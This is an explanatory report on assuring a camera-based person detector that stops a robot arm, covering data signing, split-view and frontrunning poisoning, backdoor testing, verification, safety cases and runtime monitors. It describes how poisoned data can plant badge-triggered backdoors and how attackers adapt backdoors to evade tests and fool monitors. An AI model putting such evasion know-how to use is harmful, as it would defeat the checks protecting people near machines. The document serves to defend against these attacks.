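A cryptographic hash is a short code that a computer calculates from a file, such as a training image. Changing a single pixel changes the code. The team stores the code, calculates it again before training and compares the two. An attacker who can replace both the image and the stored code can defeat this check, so the team adds a digital signature. The person who approves the data signs the code with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can verify who signed it and that the data has not changed since.

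The NSA advises anyone who revises data to sign the revision, and developers to verify the database's certificate at the start of each training run. If the check fails, they should abort the run and audit the whole database. The NSA also recommends signature methods that would resist future quantum computers, which makes sense for a robot that may run for 20 years.

A signature shows only that data have not changed since they were signed. If an intruder swaps images before the manager signs the data set, the swapped images will pass every later signature check. The Australian Signals Directorate (2025), Australia's cyber security agency, similarly warns that verifying data from outside sources detects only changes made after publication. Anyone who steals the signing key can also sign any data they choose.

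Some large image collections are only lists of web addresses, and some of those addresses have expired. An attacker can buy them and replace the pictures, which NSA calls split-view poisoning. Buying control of enough pictures for an attack costs roughly $1,000, and as little as $60 for one collection. If the collection's curator published a hash of each original picture, developers can discard every replacement.

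In frontrunning poisoning, the attacker edits a site such as Wikipedia just before it publishes a scheduled copy of its contents. The NSA cites an analysis in which attackers could have poisoned up to 6.5% of Wikipedia this way. Hashes do not protect against this, because the copy already contains the false material when someone calculates its hash. The publisher has to randomise the order in which it copies pages, or freeze edits long enough for people to review them.

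### Access rights and version control

No one person should be able to add images, approve them and start a training run. If these rights are divided among three people, a dismissed employee who kept one password would also need an inattentive colleague to do harm. ETSI requires separate environments for development and tuning, and allows non-public training data only there. Under this rule, the computer beside the robot would hold the finished model but none of the images. Restricting access does little to stop people from misusing rights they legitimately hold, so the signed record of changes is also needed.

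Version control links each model to the exact data, code and settings that produced it. If version 12 of the data turns out to contain poisoned images, the team can retrain on an earlier version that doesn't contain them. The team can identify that version only from the record of where the data came from. If the images arrived in version 8, for example, version 11 contains them too, and the team has to go back to version 7 or earlier.

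### Models and libraries from outside

Most companies building the detector would probably start from a model that someone else trained on millions of pictures, and run it with public software libraries. They would then depend on data they have never examined and code they did not write.

The Australian Signals Directorate reports 2025 research that found people were still uploading malicious model files to popular sharing platforms, whose security checks did not flag them. In 2024, attackers compromised a published AI library, and users who installed it also installed cryptocurrency-mining software without knowing it. Neither finding involves an injury. But mining software uses a lot of computing power, so on the robot's computer it could delay the stop signal, even though the attackers wanted only money.

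Some model file formats can store instructions alongside the model's parameters, and the computer carries out these instructions when it opens the file. An engineer who only wants to try a model may therefore give an attacker control of her computer. For this reason, the NCSC advises developers to treat third-party models as untrusted code, scan them and open them in an isolated environment. The table lists further controls and their limits.

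| Control | Use for the detector | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory of components | When someone reports a flawed library, the builder can find every robot that uses it | It does not reveal flaws that nobody has reported |
| Signed files | The builder can check that the model comes unchanged from its supplier | The supplier may have signed a poisoned model |
| Safe file formats | The file holds only parameters, so opening it runs no hidden code | The parameters may still contain a backdoor |
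| Supplier's certificate | The supplier confirms that its training data include no known compromised data | Neither side may know about the compromise |
| Retraining on protected data | Further training on the builder's own images may weaken a backdoor | It may leave the backdoor partly intact and make the detector worse at other things |

The inventory is usually a software bill of materials, which lists all components and their versions. According to the Australian Signals Directorate, bills of materials that also cover models and data are only emerging. The Directorate sees almost no disadvantages in safe formats, so they are the easiest control in the table to justify.

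Some suppliers may publish the parts and instructions a user needs to rebuild a model and compare the result with the original. This works well for ordinary software but is harder for neural networks, because the same training on different chips can produce slightly different parameters. The hashes then don't match even though nobody has tampered with anything.

ETSI allows an operator to use a poorly documented model if it records why, assesses the risk and adds other controls. A company might do this when only one supplier offers a model that works from a camera three metres up. A short note would be enough for the photo sorter. If the detector is the only means of stopping the arm, the builder would have to explain how it can claim one miss in 5,000 entries for a model whose origin it doesn't know. Training a smaller model from scratch on its own signed images might be cheaper than producing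 that explanation, and NCSC notes that simpler models can also be easier to interpret. However, the builder would still depend on outside libraries and would need far more images of its own.

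## Controls during training, testing and approval

A team with clean, well-labelled images can still produce a poor detector, because training takes many steps and a mistake in any of them may go unnoticed until someone walks into the cell. The team can review the planned steps for such mistakes before the first training run.

### Failure analysis of the training process

A process failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) examines the steps of a process rather than the parts of a machine. ISO/IEC TR 5469 suggests using it to find sources of bias and other limitations in training before deployment. For each step, the team asks how it could go wrong, what effects that would have, why it might happen and whether an existing check would catch it.

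*Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications* (2022) scores each failure for severity, occurrence and lack of detectability. Multiplying the three scores gives a "risk priority number", and the team deals with the failures with the highest numbers first. On scales of 1 to 10, like those in *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (2022), the maximum is 1,000. The scores in this table are illustrative.

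| Step | Possible failure | Effect | Severity | Occurrence | Difficulty of detection | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling | Labellers mark only people who are fully visible | The detector misses a technician half hidden by the conveyor | 9 | 5 | 4 | 180 |
| Compression | Rounding the model's parameters for the robot's small computer makes it miss faint figures | The detector misses people at dusk | 9 | 4 | 7 | 252 |
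| Training on rented computers | An intruder adds images that create a backdoor | The detector misses anyone who wears a certain badge | 10 | 2 | 9 | 180 |

Compression gets the highest priority number because the team planned to test only the uncompressed model. If the team tests the exact file that the robot will run, the difficulty of detection might drop from 7 to 2, which would lower the priority number to 72.

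The labelling mistake and the intruder both score 180, although the mistake is common and fairly easy to find, while the intruder is rare and almost impossible to detect. *Towards Quality Management* questions whether simply multiplying the three scores makes sense. The intruder's occurrence score is also little more than a guess. The team should therefore address every failure that could kill someone, and use the scores only to decide which to address first.

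Khlaaf objects on more basic grounds that hardware techniques such as FMEA assume random failures and so do not apply to the performance and dependability of machine-learning models. This is a good reason not to treat a model's failure to detect a person as a random hardware failure. The objection is weaker against a process FMEA, which examines what people do during training and needs no failure rate for the model. *Beyond the ML Model* (2023) applies FMEA to the data processing that creates a training set for image generators. *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (2022) instead starts from the weaknesses of a trained model and traces them back to gaps in its data or limits of its architecture. With either approach, the finished table contains only the failures that someone thought of.

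### Adversarial training

Ordinary training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce its average loss on the training images. Adversarial training first replaces each image with the worst version that an attacker could make within set limits:

**Find the parameters θ that minimise the average, over all images x with labels y, of max L(θ, x + δ, y), where the maximum is over all allowed changes δ**

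L is the loss. The allowed changes might be all those that alter each pixel value by at most 2/255 of the full brightness range. The computer holds the parameters fixed and searches for a change that increases the loss. It does this by repeatedly taking a small step in the direction that increases the loss fastest and trimming any change that exceeds the limit. It then holds the altered image fixed, adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss, and repeats both steps.

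Suppose the detector gives a 90% probability of "person" for an image of a technician. With a common loss function, the negative logarithm of that probability, the loss is 0.11. If an allowed change to the image reduces the probability to 10%, the loss rises to 2.3. Adversarial training tries to lower this higher loss. With ten search steps per image, it takes roughly 11 times as much computation as ordinary training.

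The loss of accuracy on ordinary images can be large. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) gives results for a related method, certified training, on a standard collection of small photographs. A network trained against changes of up to 2/255 classified 84% of unaltered images correctly, but accuracy was 57% for the same type of network trained against changes of up to 8/255.

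A failed attack on the detector shows only that this attack does not work within the chosen limits. A better search might still find a damaging change within those limits, and the test provides no evidence about changes outside them, such as a pattern printed on a vest.

### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing gives a mathematical guarantee that does not depend on the type of attack. The computer makes many copies of a camera image, adds random noise to each, runs the model on all of them and takes the most common answer. If an attacker alters the image slightly, the distribution of noisy copies stays almost the same, so the share of copies that produces each answer can change only a little.

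Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise, pA a lower bound on the probability of the most common answer, and pB an upper bound on the probability of the runner-up. The answer then stays the same for every image within a distance R of the original:

**R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))**

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. The distance between two images is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their pixel values. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, with σ = 0.5, pA = 0.99 and pB = 0.01, then R is 0.25 × (2.33 + 2.33), or about 1.16.

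A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. An attacker who spreads the distance of 1.16 evenly across them can change each value by only 0.003, less than one of the usual 255 brightness steps. The guarantee is useful against such changes, which people cannot see.

The guarantee does not cover a large visible patch, because big changes to a few pixels add up quickly. Turning a single pixel from black to white gives a distance of 1.73. A badge that covers 50 by 50 pixels, or 5% of the image, and changes each value by 0.5 gives a distance of about 43, which is 37 times the guaranteed radius. The stickers on stop signs described earlier were attacks of this kind. More noise would increase the radius, but noise of 0.5 is already half the brightness range and could hide a dark figure against a dark machine.

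The guarantee also applies only to the vote, so a robot that runs the plain model once per image to save time doesn't have this protection. About 300 noisy copies that all give the same answer are enough for 95% confidence that pA is at least 0.99, but for a camera that takes ten images a second, this means running the model 3,000 times a second. The guarantee is only that the answer stays the same, so a detector that overlooks a crouching technician may also overlook her in every slightly altered image.

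### Formal verification

Formal verification checks a neural network by proof instead of by sampling inputs. An engineer gives the network, a set of inputs and a required property of the outputs to a program called a verifier. The verifier either proves that the property holds for every input in the set, finds a counterexample, or stops without a result.

Many verifiers calculate bounds layer by layer. Suppose an input x lies between 0 and 1, two neurons each pass on x, and the output subtracts one from the other. The true output is always 0. A verifier that tracks only the range of each neuron has two values between 0 and 1, so it calculates that their difference lies between −1 and 1. This bound is too loose to prove that the output stays above −0.6. If the verifier splits the input range into a lower and an upper half, it gets an output range of −0.5 to 0.5 for each half, and the proof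 succeeds. The best tools use tighter bounds than this, but they also split problems into smaller ones, and the number of cases can grow very quickly.

The 2026 competition gives a good picture of the sizes that researchers now attempt.

| Network | Parameters | Type of problem |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | Turn advice must have ten safety properties |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | Changes of up to 1/255 per pixel value |
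| Classifier for 200 kinds of image | 3.6 million | Small changes to an image |
| VGG-16, a well-known image classifier | 138 million | Changes to anything from one pixel to the whole image |

The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track (94%), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. This rate does not measure performance on large networks, because only 18 of the problems involved VGG-16. Participants also voted on which sets of problems to include.

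In a separate trial on six image classifiers, α,β-CROWN failed to solve 5% of 60,000 problems within the limit of 1,000 seconds per problem. One of the classifiers was the network with 84% accuracy described above. A wider version reached 85%, but the share of images for which the verifier could also prove the answer stable against changes of up to 2/255 fell from 66% to 60%, and more than twice as many problems timed out. A builder who wants proofs may therefore have to choose a smaller, slightly less accurate detector.

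One set of problems in the competition is close to what the robot needs. The verifier has to prove that at least one of a simplified object detector's boxes still finds the same object after any change within the limits. The images are only 52 by 52 pixels, so if one covered a cell 5.2 metres wide, each pixel would show a ten-centimetre square, and a technician's hand would fill about one pixel.

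Even a successful proof can cover too few situations. The engineer can write "each pixel value changes by at most 2/255" as a formula, but has no formula for "any technician who crouches". Proofs about camera images therefore usually start from a particular photograph and don't show what the detector will do with the next one. In another set of problems in the competition, an indoor camera moves by as little as a hundredth of a millimetre, but a forklift that bumps the camera's post could move it by several centimetres.

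The verifier may be wrong. Eight of the 13 tools in the competition gave at least one incorrect result or failed to supply a valid counterexample. The winner did so once, and the tool in fourth place did so 94 times. Many verifiers also assume exact arithmetic, but the robot's chip rounds numbers, so a proof may not hold on the chip. Ladner and colleagues describe a longer-term goal of producing proofs that other software could check. Until then, the builder could run two independently written verifiers and investigate any disagreement.

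Independence is becoming harder to judge, however. The runner-up, Vibecheck, had no incorrect results on that list, and its developers wrote it in two months, mainly with an AI coding assistant. If the builder's team used the same assistant to write the detector's software, both programs might contain the same mistake.

### Tests for hidden triggers

A model with a backdoor can pass all the tests described so far, because the backdoor stays inactive on normal inputs and its trigger lies outside the small input changes that smoothing and verification cover. The team therefore has to look for backdoors separately.

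IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, began a programme on backdoors in AI models in 2020. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026) describes two main kinds of test for a finished model. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the parameters without running the model. It is fast and works best on small models when the tester has other models for comparison, but in large models the traces of a backdoor become too faint to detect. Trigger inversion works backwards to find an input pattern that activates the backdoor. It needs far more computation but was arguably the most successful approach in the programme's competitions.

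For the person detector, trigger inversion could search for a small pattern that makes people disappear from hundreds of different images. If a pattern the size of a badge works on all of them, the team has reason to suspect a backdoor. This isn't proof, because models also learn false shortcuts by themselves, which Reese and colleagues call "natural" trojans. For example, if nobody in the training images stood on the yellow part of the floor, the detector might learn that yellow means "no person". The builder has to correct the problem in either case, but only a deliberate backdoor is a reason to investigate the supplier.

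Object detectors are harder to test for backdoors than models that give each image a single label, and many existing tests assume one label per image. *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* (2026) explains that a trigger can make a detector misidentify objects, overlook them or invent new ones, and that one backdoor can cause all three errors across a whole scene. In the paper's experiments, none of the existing methods examined worked well against whole-scene attacks. *BadDet+* (2026) also finds few effective defences for object detectors and reports gaps in how researchers have evaluated attacks on them.

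Passing a backdoor test is weaker evidence that a model is clean if the attacker knew about the test. Suppose a test catches 90% of backdoors and wrongly flags 5% of clean models. A pass then reduces the odds that the model has a backdoor to about a tenth of what they were. But attackers can adapt their poisoned data or training to evade known tests, as *TED-LaST* (2025) describes. If the test catches only 10% of these adapted backdoors, a pass barely changes the odds.

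A team that finds a backdoor may be unable to remove it. ISO/IEC suggest pruning, which deletes parts of the network that normal images hardly activate, followed by light retraining on protected data. According to Reese and colleagues, such measures can reduce the threat, but completely removing a backdoor without harming the model's normal performance is still an unsolved problem. If the model is the only means of stopping the arm, replacing the model is safer than trying to repair it.

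### Attacks by independent testers

The detector's developers tend to test for problems they already have in mind. Independent testers, known as a red team, might tape patterns to the fence, crawl under a blanket or try to overload the robot's computer. Reese and colleagues recommend that a dedicated red team or a certification body test AI before organisations use it in critical systems.

If a single vest hides its wearer from the detector, that is enough to reject the detector. If the testers try 400 disguises over two weeks and none works, the builder knows only that they failed with the time and access they had. Bloomfield and Rushby write that random testing, red teaming and robustness checks give "very low confidence" when nobody understands in detail how a system works. The testers' report should at least state whether they had a copy of the model, because an attacker who steals one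 can search for weaknesses for months.

### Simulation, physical trials and hardware faults

A team that wants to rely on simulated entries has to test the simulator too. ISO/IEC list four checks: whether the simulator suits the purpose, whether it can reveal the faults that matter, whether its own code is correct, and whether its results match reality. The level of detail depends on the purpose. If the cell never operates at night, for example, the team doesn't have to check how the simulated camera behaves in the dark.

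Physical trials can reveal effects that are difficult to simulate, such as hardware delays. For example, the simulated arm might stop 0.3 seconds after the detector registers a person, while the real arm takes 0.5 seconds because the stop signal is queued behind other messages. The team should repeat the stop many times in the finished cell and use the slowest results. If the simulation and the trials agree, the team can use the simulator for similar scenes, but the team still has no evidence about scenes it never staged.

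The detector can also fail because of an error in the chip that runs it. In hardware fault injection, engineers cause such errors on purpose, for instance by changing individual parameters in memory. According to ISO/IEC, deep neural networks have shown little vulnerability to temporary memory errors, and fault injection can identify the parts that are vulnerable.

The average can be misleading because the effect of a flip depends on which bit changes. In the common 32-bit format, a parameter of 0.5 changes by less than a ten-millionth if its last bit flips. If the highest bit of its exponent flips, it becomes about 1.7 × 10³⁸, which can ruin every later calculation. If the system misses no one in a test of 3,000 random bit flips, the engineers can be 95% confident that fewer than one flip in 1,000 would cause it to miss a person under the tested conditions. This is useful evidence about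 random hardware failures, but it gives little assurance against an attacker, who would choose which bit to flip.

### Approval through a safety case

After testing, someone has to decide whether the robot may run, based on results that each have gaps. A safety case organises this decision. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes its three basic elements: a claim, which is a statement that is true or false; evidence, which consists of results that people can trust; and an argument for why the evidence supports the claim.

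A safety case also includes assumptions about use and should record defeaters, which are reasons the argument might fail. The next table outlines a case for the robot cell in which the detector is the only means of stopping the arm. The main claim is that the arm will not hit people more often than the tolerable frequency.

| Supporting claim | Argument | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
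| The detector may miss up to one person in 5,000 | A higher rate would cause more harm than is tolerable | Hazard and risk analysis | Someone enters about once every two years |
| The detector stays within this limit | A detector that exceeded it would probably have failed the test | 15,000 staged entries without a miss | Real entries resemble the staged ones |
| The robot runs the tested model | A different file would have a different hash | Signed hash, which the controller checks at start-up | Nobody has stolen the signing key |
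| The arm stops in time | The slowest stop is quicker than a person can reach the arm | Repeated stops in the finished cell | Nobody speeds up the arm |

Suppose a red team now discovers that the detector ignores anyone wearing a certain reflective badge, because the supplier's model had a backdoor before the builder received it. The evidence in the table is still correct, but it did not reveal the backdoor. Nobody wore the badge in the 15,000 staged entries, and the matching hash confirms only that the robot is running the model with the backdoor.

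The security finding invalidates the safety claim because it contradicts the assumption that real entries resemble the staged ones. An attacker can choose to bring the badge, so the builder cannot dismiss it as a rare condition. Testing more entries without the badge would not make the argument valid.

Under Bloomfield and Rushby's Assurance 2.0 approach, the developer must refute every defeater or accept it as a remaining risk before the case is complete. The builder cannot refute this one, and the risk is too high to accept. The builder could instead change the design so that the main claim rests on the light curtain and the higher fence, which together met the target without the detector in the earlier example. The builder would then have to address defeaters to the new case, such as the possibility that a technician switches off the curtain.

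### The problem of confirmation

Critics of safety cases point out that the people who write them usually want the system approved. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) calls writing a safety case an example of motivated reasoning, which exposes developers to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for information that supports what they already believe. For example, the robot's builder, having paid for the detector and promised a delivery date, may describe 15,000 clean entries at length without asking who took part in them. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) adds that safety cases often contain unstated assumptions that can create false confidence when reviewers overlook them.

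Bloomfield and Rushby take this criticism seriously and regard complacency and confirmation bias as the main hazards of assurance. In Assurance 2.0, their response to it, developers record their doubts as defeaters and keep them in the assurance case even after refuting them, so that later reviewers can see which doubts the developers considered. Developers can also write a counter-case arguing that the system is unsafe.

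They also ask how much the evidence supports the opposite claim. In the earlier test with 150 entries at dusk, a detector that misses one person in 100 would pass 22% of the time, and one that misses one in 5,000 would pass 97% of the time. A pass is therefore only about four times as likely with the good detector as with the bad one. A developer who asks only whether the result fits the claim would not notice how weak the evidence is. With 300 entries, a pass would be about 19 times as likely with the good detector.

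Bloomfield and Rushby also distinguish a measurement from the useful conclusion someone wants to draw from it. Moving from "The detector missed nobody in 15,000 staged entries" to "The detector will miss at most one person in 5,000 in this cell" requires a justification that others can examine, and this step failed in the badge example.

They prefer arguments from design to arguments from probability where both are possible. Their example is the fear that a civil nuclear reactor could explode like a bomb. Showing that the reactor doesn't contain enough fissile material for such an explosion is a stronger argument than calculating that one is unlikely. Similarly, the robot's builder would have a stronger case if the arm were too weak to injure anyone.

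These methods still depend on the people who use them. *Assessing confidence* accepts that developers will make the strongest argument they can, and adds a systematic search for defeaters as a separate, negative part of the case. But according to *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters*, that search can suffer from confirmation bias and uneven expertise, and become superficial. For example, a developer could list and refute ten easy doubts but leave out any about the supplier's model.

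The pipeline that Lee and colleagues propose includes a safeguard against this. Developers build the case, and a government body or an accredited third party then uses a separate "validator" to check whether it is complete and consistent, whether the evidence is authentic and whether the controls remain effective. A registry stores the approved versions so that others can compare them and trace changes. People who did not build the robot therefore make part of the judgement, although they may still have to rely on tests that the builder chose and paid for. The review would be more useful if the reviewing body could order its own tests, for example from a red team that reports to it instead of the builder.

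Lee and colleagues also point out that many AI applications depend on models that other companies may update without notice. The case should therefore name the exact version it covers, and the controller should not start the arm with any other version.

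## Controls in the running system

Even an approved detector will eventually miss someone, so the robot's designers have to prevent a wrong output from causing an injury. ISO/IEC prefer a system that stays safe when a component fails over one that relies only on a better model. Clause 10 of TR 5469 describes three ways to build such a system: a monitor that switches to a simpler back-up, a safety envelope that limits the AI's outputs, and a vote across the outputs of several models. One may be enough, but designers can also combine them.

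### A monitor and a back-up

In the robot cell, the camera sends each image to the detector and a monitor. The detector searches the image for people, while the monitor checks for signs that the detector may be wrong, such as an unusually dark image. If the monitor finds one, a switch overrides the detector and gives control to the back-up, which uses no AI. The back-up can be a conventional controller, or it can cut the power so that the spring-loaded brake stops the arm.

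Engineers call this the Simplex architecture. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) explains that the back-up does not have to match the AI's abilities. A brake can only stop a welding arm, but it is far easier to verify than a neural network. Rueß and Burton argue in *Safe AI* (2022) that developing the monitor and the switch with traditional methods effectively takes the AI off the safety-critical path.

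A short formula gives the probability that the whole arrangement fails:

**Residual failure = p × [(1 − c) + c × b]**

Here p is the probability that the AI fails, c is the share of its failures that the monitor detects, and b is the probability that the back-up fails after taking over. The term 1 − c covers failures that the monitor does not detect, and c × b covers failures that it detects but the back-up does not handle. The figures in the table are illustrative.

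| Case | p | c | b | Residual failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good monitor and back-up | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.001 | 0.00011 |
| Monitor detects half the failures | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.001 | 0.005 |
| Back-up fails three times in ten | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.3 | 0.0031 |
| Attack that always fools the AI and escapes the monitor half the time | 1 | 0.5 | 0.001 | 0.5 |

A detector that misses one person in 100 fails 50 times as often as the limit of 0.0002 allows, so it cannot be the only means of stopping the robot cell. Adding the good monitor and back-up brings the system within the limit. Most of the remaining risk comes from failures that the monitor does not detect, so a better brake would hardly help. Under attack, the same equipment fails about half the time.

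### How well monitors detect failures

Recent measurements suggest that detecting 99% of a vision model's failures is very difficult. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) tested three monitors on a model that finds runways in images taken during landing. The first checked whether the aircraft's position and attitude were within the operational design domain (ODD). The second detected unfamiliar inputs by comparing the image's brightness, saturation and two similar properties with those of the training images. The third looked for unusual patterns inside the model after it had processed the image.

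The model made an error on 20.2% of the 2,212 synthetic test images, which showed 79 runways that were not in its training data. The table converts the published results into three more practical figures.

| Monitor | Errors caught | Correct results rejected | Error rate in accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 20.2% |
| Operating conditions | 23% | 20% | 19.6% |
| Unfamiliar images | 20% | 19% | 19.9% |
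| Patterns inside the model | 20% | 8% | 18.1% |
| All three | 48% | 39% | 17.7% |

Together, the monitors caught nearly half the errors, but they also rejected so many good results that the error rate among accepted images was only slightly lower than before. The monitor for unfamiliar images did barely better than rejecting images at random, which would have left the error rate at 20.2%. Dario and colleagues conclude that the system would be available too rarely for safety-critical use.

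The comparison is a little harsh, because some rejected images did lie outside the ODD, where the aircraft should not rely on the model even if it is right. Dario and colleagues also chose a simple method of detecting unfamiliar images to illustrate the principle. When they added random noise to the images, this monitor rejected practically all of them, including many that the model could still handle. With a moderate frosted-glass blur, it caught only about 16% of the model's errors.

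An unfamiliar image is not necessarily difficult for the detector, which can also miss someone in a familiar scene. In *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026) therefore trained a monitor to predict missed people directly. It compares the detector's internal features with those of a large general-purpose vision model and rejects the image if they do not match.

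The monitor was tested on 2,693 everyday photographs and set to reject about 5% of the images in which the detector had found everyone. Without the monitor, the detector found 64.3% of the people. In the images that the monitor accepted, it found 84.5%. When three methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs were used in place of the monitor, this figure was only 65.1% to 65.5%.

The improvement was much smaller in new conditions. In bad weather, the figure rose from 66.1% to 71.4%. Across six unfamiliar kinds of image, including sketches and cartoons, the average rose from 29.1% to 34.2%. The paper's conclusion gives a figure of about 85% for both familiar and new conditions, which contradicts these results.

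Even with a false alarm rate of 5%, the arm in the robot cell would stop about every two seconds at ten images a second if each rejected image caused a stop. The controller could wait for several rejected images in a row, but a person would get closer to the arm in the meantime. The monitor also has to run a second large model on each image, and Zimmermann and colleagues have not yet measured how much delay this adds.

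An attacker could craft an image that fools both the detector and the vision model. A monitor for unfamiliar inputs may miss this image, because the changes can be too small to make it look unusual.

These results limit Rueß and Burton's argument. An engineer can build a conventional monitor that measures the arm's speed, but has no simple rule for deciding whether an image contains a person. A laser scanner could check the detector's output, but if the scanner finds people reliably enough to do that, the builder should ask whether it could trigger the stop by itself.

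### When the back-up takes over

A back-up's probability of failure depends on the situation in which it takes over. *Race to Recovery* (2026) describes experiments in which a controller took over a real vehicle that was already sliding. A conventional path-following controller regained control in 70% of runs from the easiest starting state and in none from the hardest. A controller trained through simulated racing did so in 100% and 50% of runs, respectively.

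If the back-up always fails, the formula gives a residual failure of p, the same as with no monitor. The monitor therefore has to act while the back-up can still succeed. One method is to calculate every state the machine could reach in the next moment, and to switch to the back-up while it can still handle all of them. The racing results also cast doubt on the assumption that the conventional controller is always safer. However, a learned back-up would need its own safety evidence, a need the Simplex architecture was meant to avoid.

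Switching too often can also be dangerous. If a monitor wrongly rejects 39% of good results and the back-up fails once in 1,000 takeovers, needless switches alone add about 0.0004 to the failure probability. This is more than three times the residual failure probability of the good monitor and back-up in the table. The robot's designers can largely ignore needless switches because an unnecessary stop normally hurts nobody, but for a car in the fast lane they could be the largest risk.

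If a switch never operates during testing, the tests do not show that it works. In *Causal Scene Narration* (2026), a supervisor could replace an AI driving model with a more cautious controller, but its switching rules never triggered in the benchmark. The supervisor's measured effect came entirely from separate limits on steering and throttle. The robot's builder should trigger the switch, for example by covering the lens, and measure how long the arm takes to stop.

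### Limits on the AI's outputs

A safety envelope applies the same limits to the AI's proposals whether they are good, bad or malicious, so nobody has to detect that the AI is wrong. For example, if a learned planner proposes moving the arm at 1.5 metres per second, but a conventional function allows at most 1 metre per second in that part of the cell, the arm moves at 1.

Ullrich, Zimmer and colleagues (2025) note in *A New Perspective On AI Safety Through Control Theory Methodologies* that such limits work for many kinds of AI but restrict what the AI can do. If the limits are too tight, the planner's output just follows them and the company gains nothing from using AI.

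A fixed limit on position isn't enough for a moving arm, which cannot stop instantly. Control barrier functions solve this by also limiting how fast the arm may approach a boundary. Let h be the distance between the arm and the edge of a walkway. The arm is safe as long as h is not negative. The controller allows only movements that satisfy:

**Rate of change of h ≥ −γ × h**

The constant γ sets how fast the arm may approach the edge at a given distance. If γ is 2 per second, the arm may approach at 1 metre per second when it is 0.5 metres away, and at 0.2 metres per second when it is 0.1 metres away. At the edge it may not move any closer, so an arm that obeys this rule never crosses the edge.

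The arm must also be able to brake hard enough to obey it. With γ at 2, an arm moving at 1 metre per second has to decelerate at 2 metres per second squared. An arm that needs 0.3 seconds to stop from that speed can decelerate at about 3.3. If the designers chose a γ of 4, it would need to decelerate at 4, and the guarantee would fail.

### The robot's protective distance

People move too, so the controller has to begin stopping the arm while they are still some distance away. Suppose a person walks towards the robot at 1.6 metres per second and the arm moves towards the person at 1 metre per second. The system takes 0.2 seconds to react, and the arm then needs 0.3 seconds and 0.15 metres to stop.

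| Movement | Calculation | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Person, until the arm stands still | 1.6 × (0.2 + 0.3) | 0.80 m |
| Arm, during the reaction time | 1 × 0.2 | 0.20 m |
| Arm, while stopping | Given | 0.15 m |
| Protective distance | Sum | 1.15 m |

The designers then add allowances for measurement error. If the sensor can be wrong by ten centimetres, the arm must begin to stop when the person appears to be 1.25 metres away. Every extra tenth of a second of reaction time adds 26 centimetres to that distance, whether the delay comes from a slow model, a busy network or an attacker.

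This envelope depends on knowing where the person is. If the distance comes from the learned detector and the detector misses the person, the controller calculates a safe speed as if the cell were empty. An envelope can correct a bad decision by the planner, but not a missed detection in its own input. The builder could instead measure the distance with a laser scanner, or choose limits on speed and force that are safe wherever the person stands.

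### A trial on a fighter jet

Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested a safety envelope on a modified F-16. Their system, Guardrails, repeatedly simulates a back-up manoeuvre, a level 180-degree turn, from the aircraft's current state. It calculates the smallest safety margin, h, that would occur during the turn. It then blends the pilot's command with the back-up command:

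**Command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × back-up command, where λ = e^(−β × max(0, h))**

Far from a limit, λ is close to 0 and the pilot flies normally, but λ rises to 1 at the limit, where the back-up has full control. The constant β determines how early the system intervenes. Because control shifts gradually, the pilot doesn't feel the sudden takeover that a simple switch would cause.

Over five flights in September 2024, the system completed 14 test points. The pilot deliberately tried to fly above 22,700 feet, below 18,700 feet and across a virtual boundary, and Guardrails kept the aircraft within these limits. The force on the aircraft exceeded its 4 g limit by fractions of a g. The system had limited the commanded force, but the aircraft's response was more complicated than the model assumed.

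The system's mathematical guarantee applies to a simplified model that treats the aircraft as a single point in still air. The real aircraft can behave differently, as the overshoots show. The jet also bounced gently near the altitude limits while the pilot kept pushing against them, and the system intervened earlier than necessary near the lower limit.

In these tests, Guardrails supervised a human pilot, not an AI. If the 14 test points were independent trials, their success would support only the claim that the failure rate is below about one in five. Singletary runs a company that develops products from this technology, so an independent trial would be valuable. Still, the flights are good evidence that a safety envelope can work on a fast machine. The aircraft had instruments to measure its altitude and position, but the robot cannot measure where people are as directly.

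### Why redundant models fail together

With three detectors, the controller can take a majority vote. If each misses one person in 100 and their misses are independent, at least two miss the same person about three times in 10,000. If instead one miss in five has a cause that affects all three, such as steam, the majority misses about 22 people in 10,000, seven times as many.

The builder might prefer to trigger the arm's protective stop if any detector reports a person. If the detectors' misses were independent, this would reduce the miss rate to one in a million, but the shared cause of misses keeps it at about one in 500. False alarms would also become up to three times as frequent.

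Models trained on similar data have similar gaps. If public image collections contain few crouching people, three companies that use them may all produce detectors that overlook a crouching technician. The companies may also start from the same pre-trained model or follow the same labelling rules. An attacker may therefore need only one pattern to fool all three detectors.

Bugaud (2026), in *Hidden Clones*, measured this effect in 17 models that answer questions about images. They came from eight families, each with a common design and similar training. Statistically, they behaved like only 2.5 to 3.6 independent voters, depending on the test. A standard approximation shows why:

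**Effective number of voters = n / [1 + (n − 1) × ρ]**

Here n is the number of models and ρ is the correlation between their errors. Bugaud found an average correlation of 0.67 between models from the same family, so five such models count as about 1.4 independent voters. Models from different families still had a correlation of 0.53. On 1.5% to 6.5% of questions, the most accurate model was right but the others outvoted it. Giving each family a single vote corrected the result on about a quarter of these questions in one test, but reduced accuracy on easier ones.

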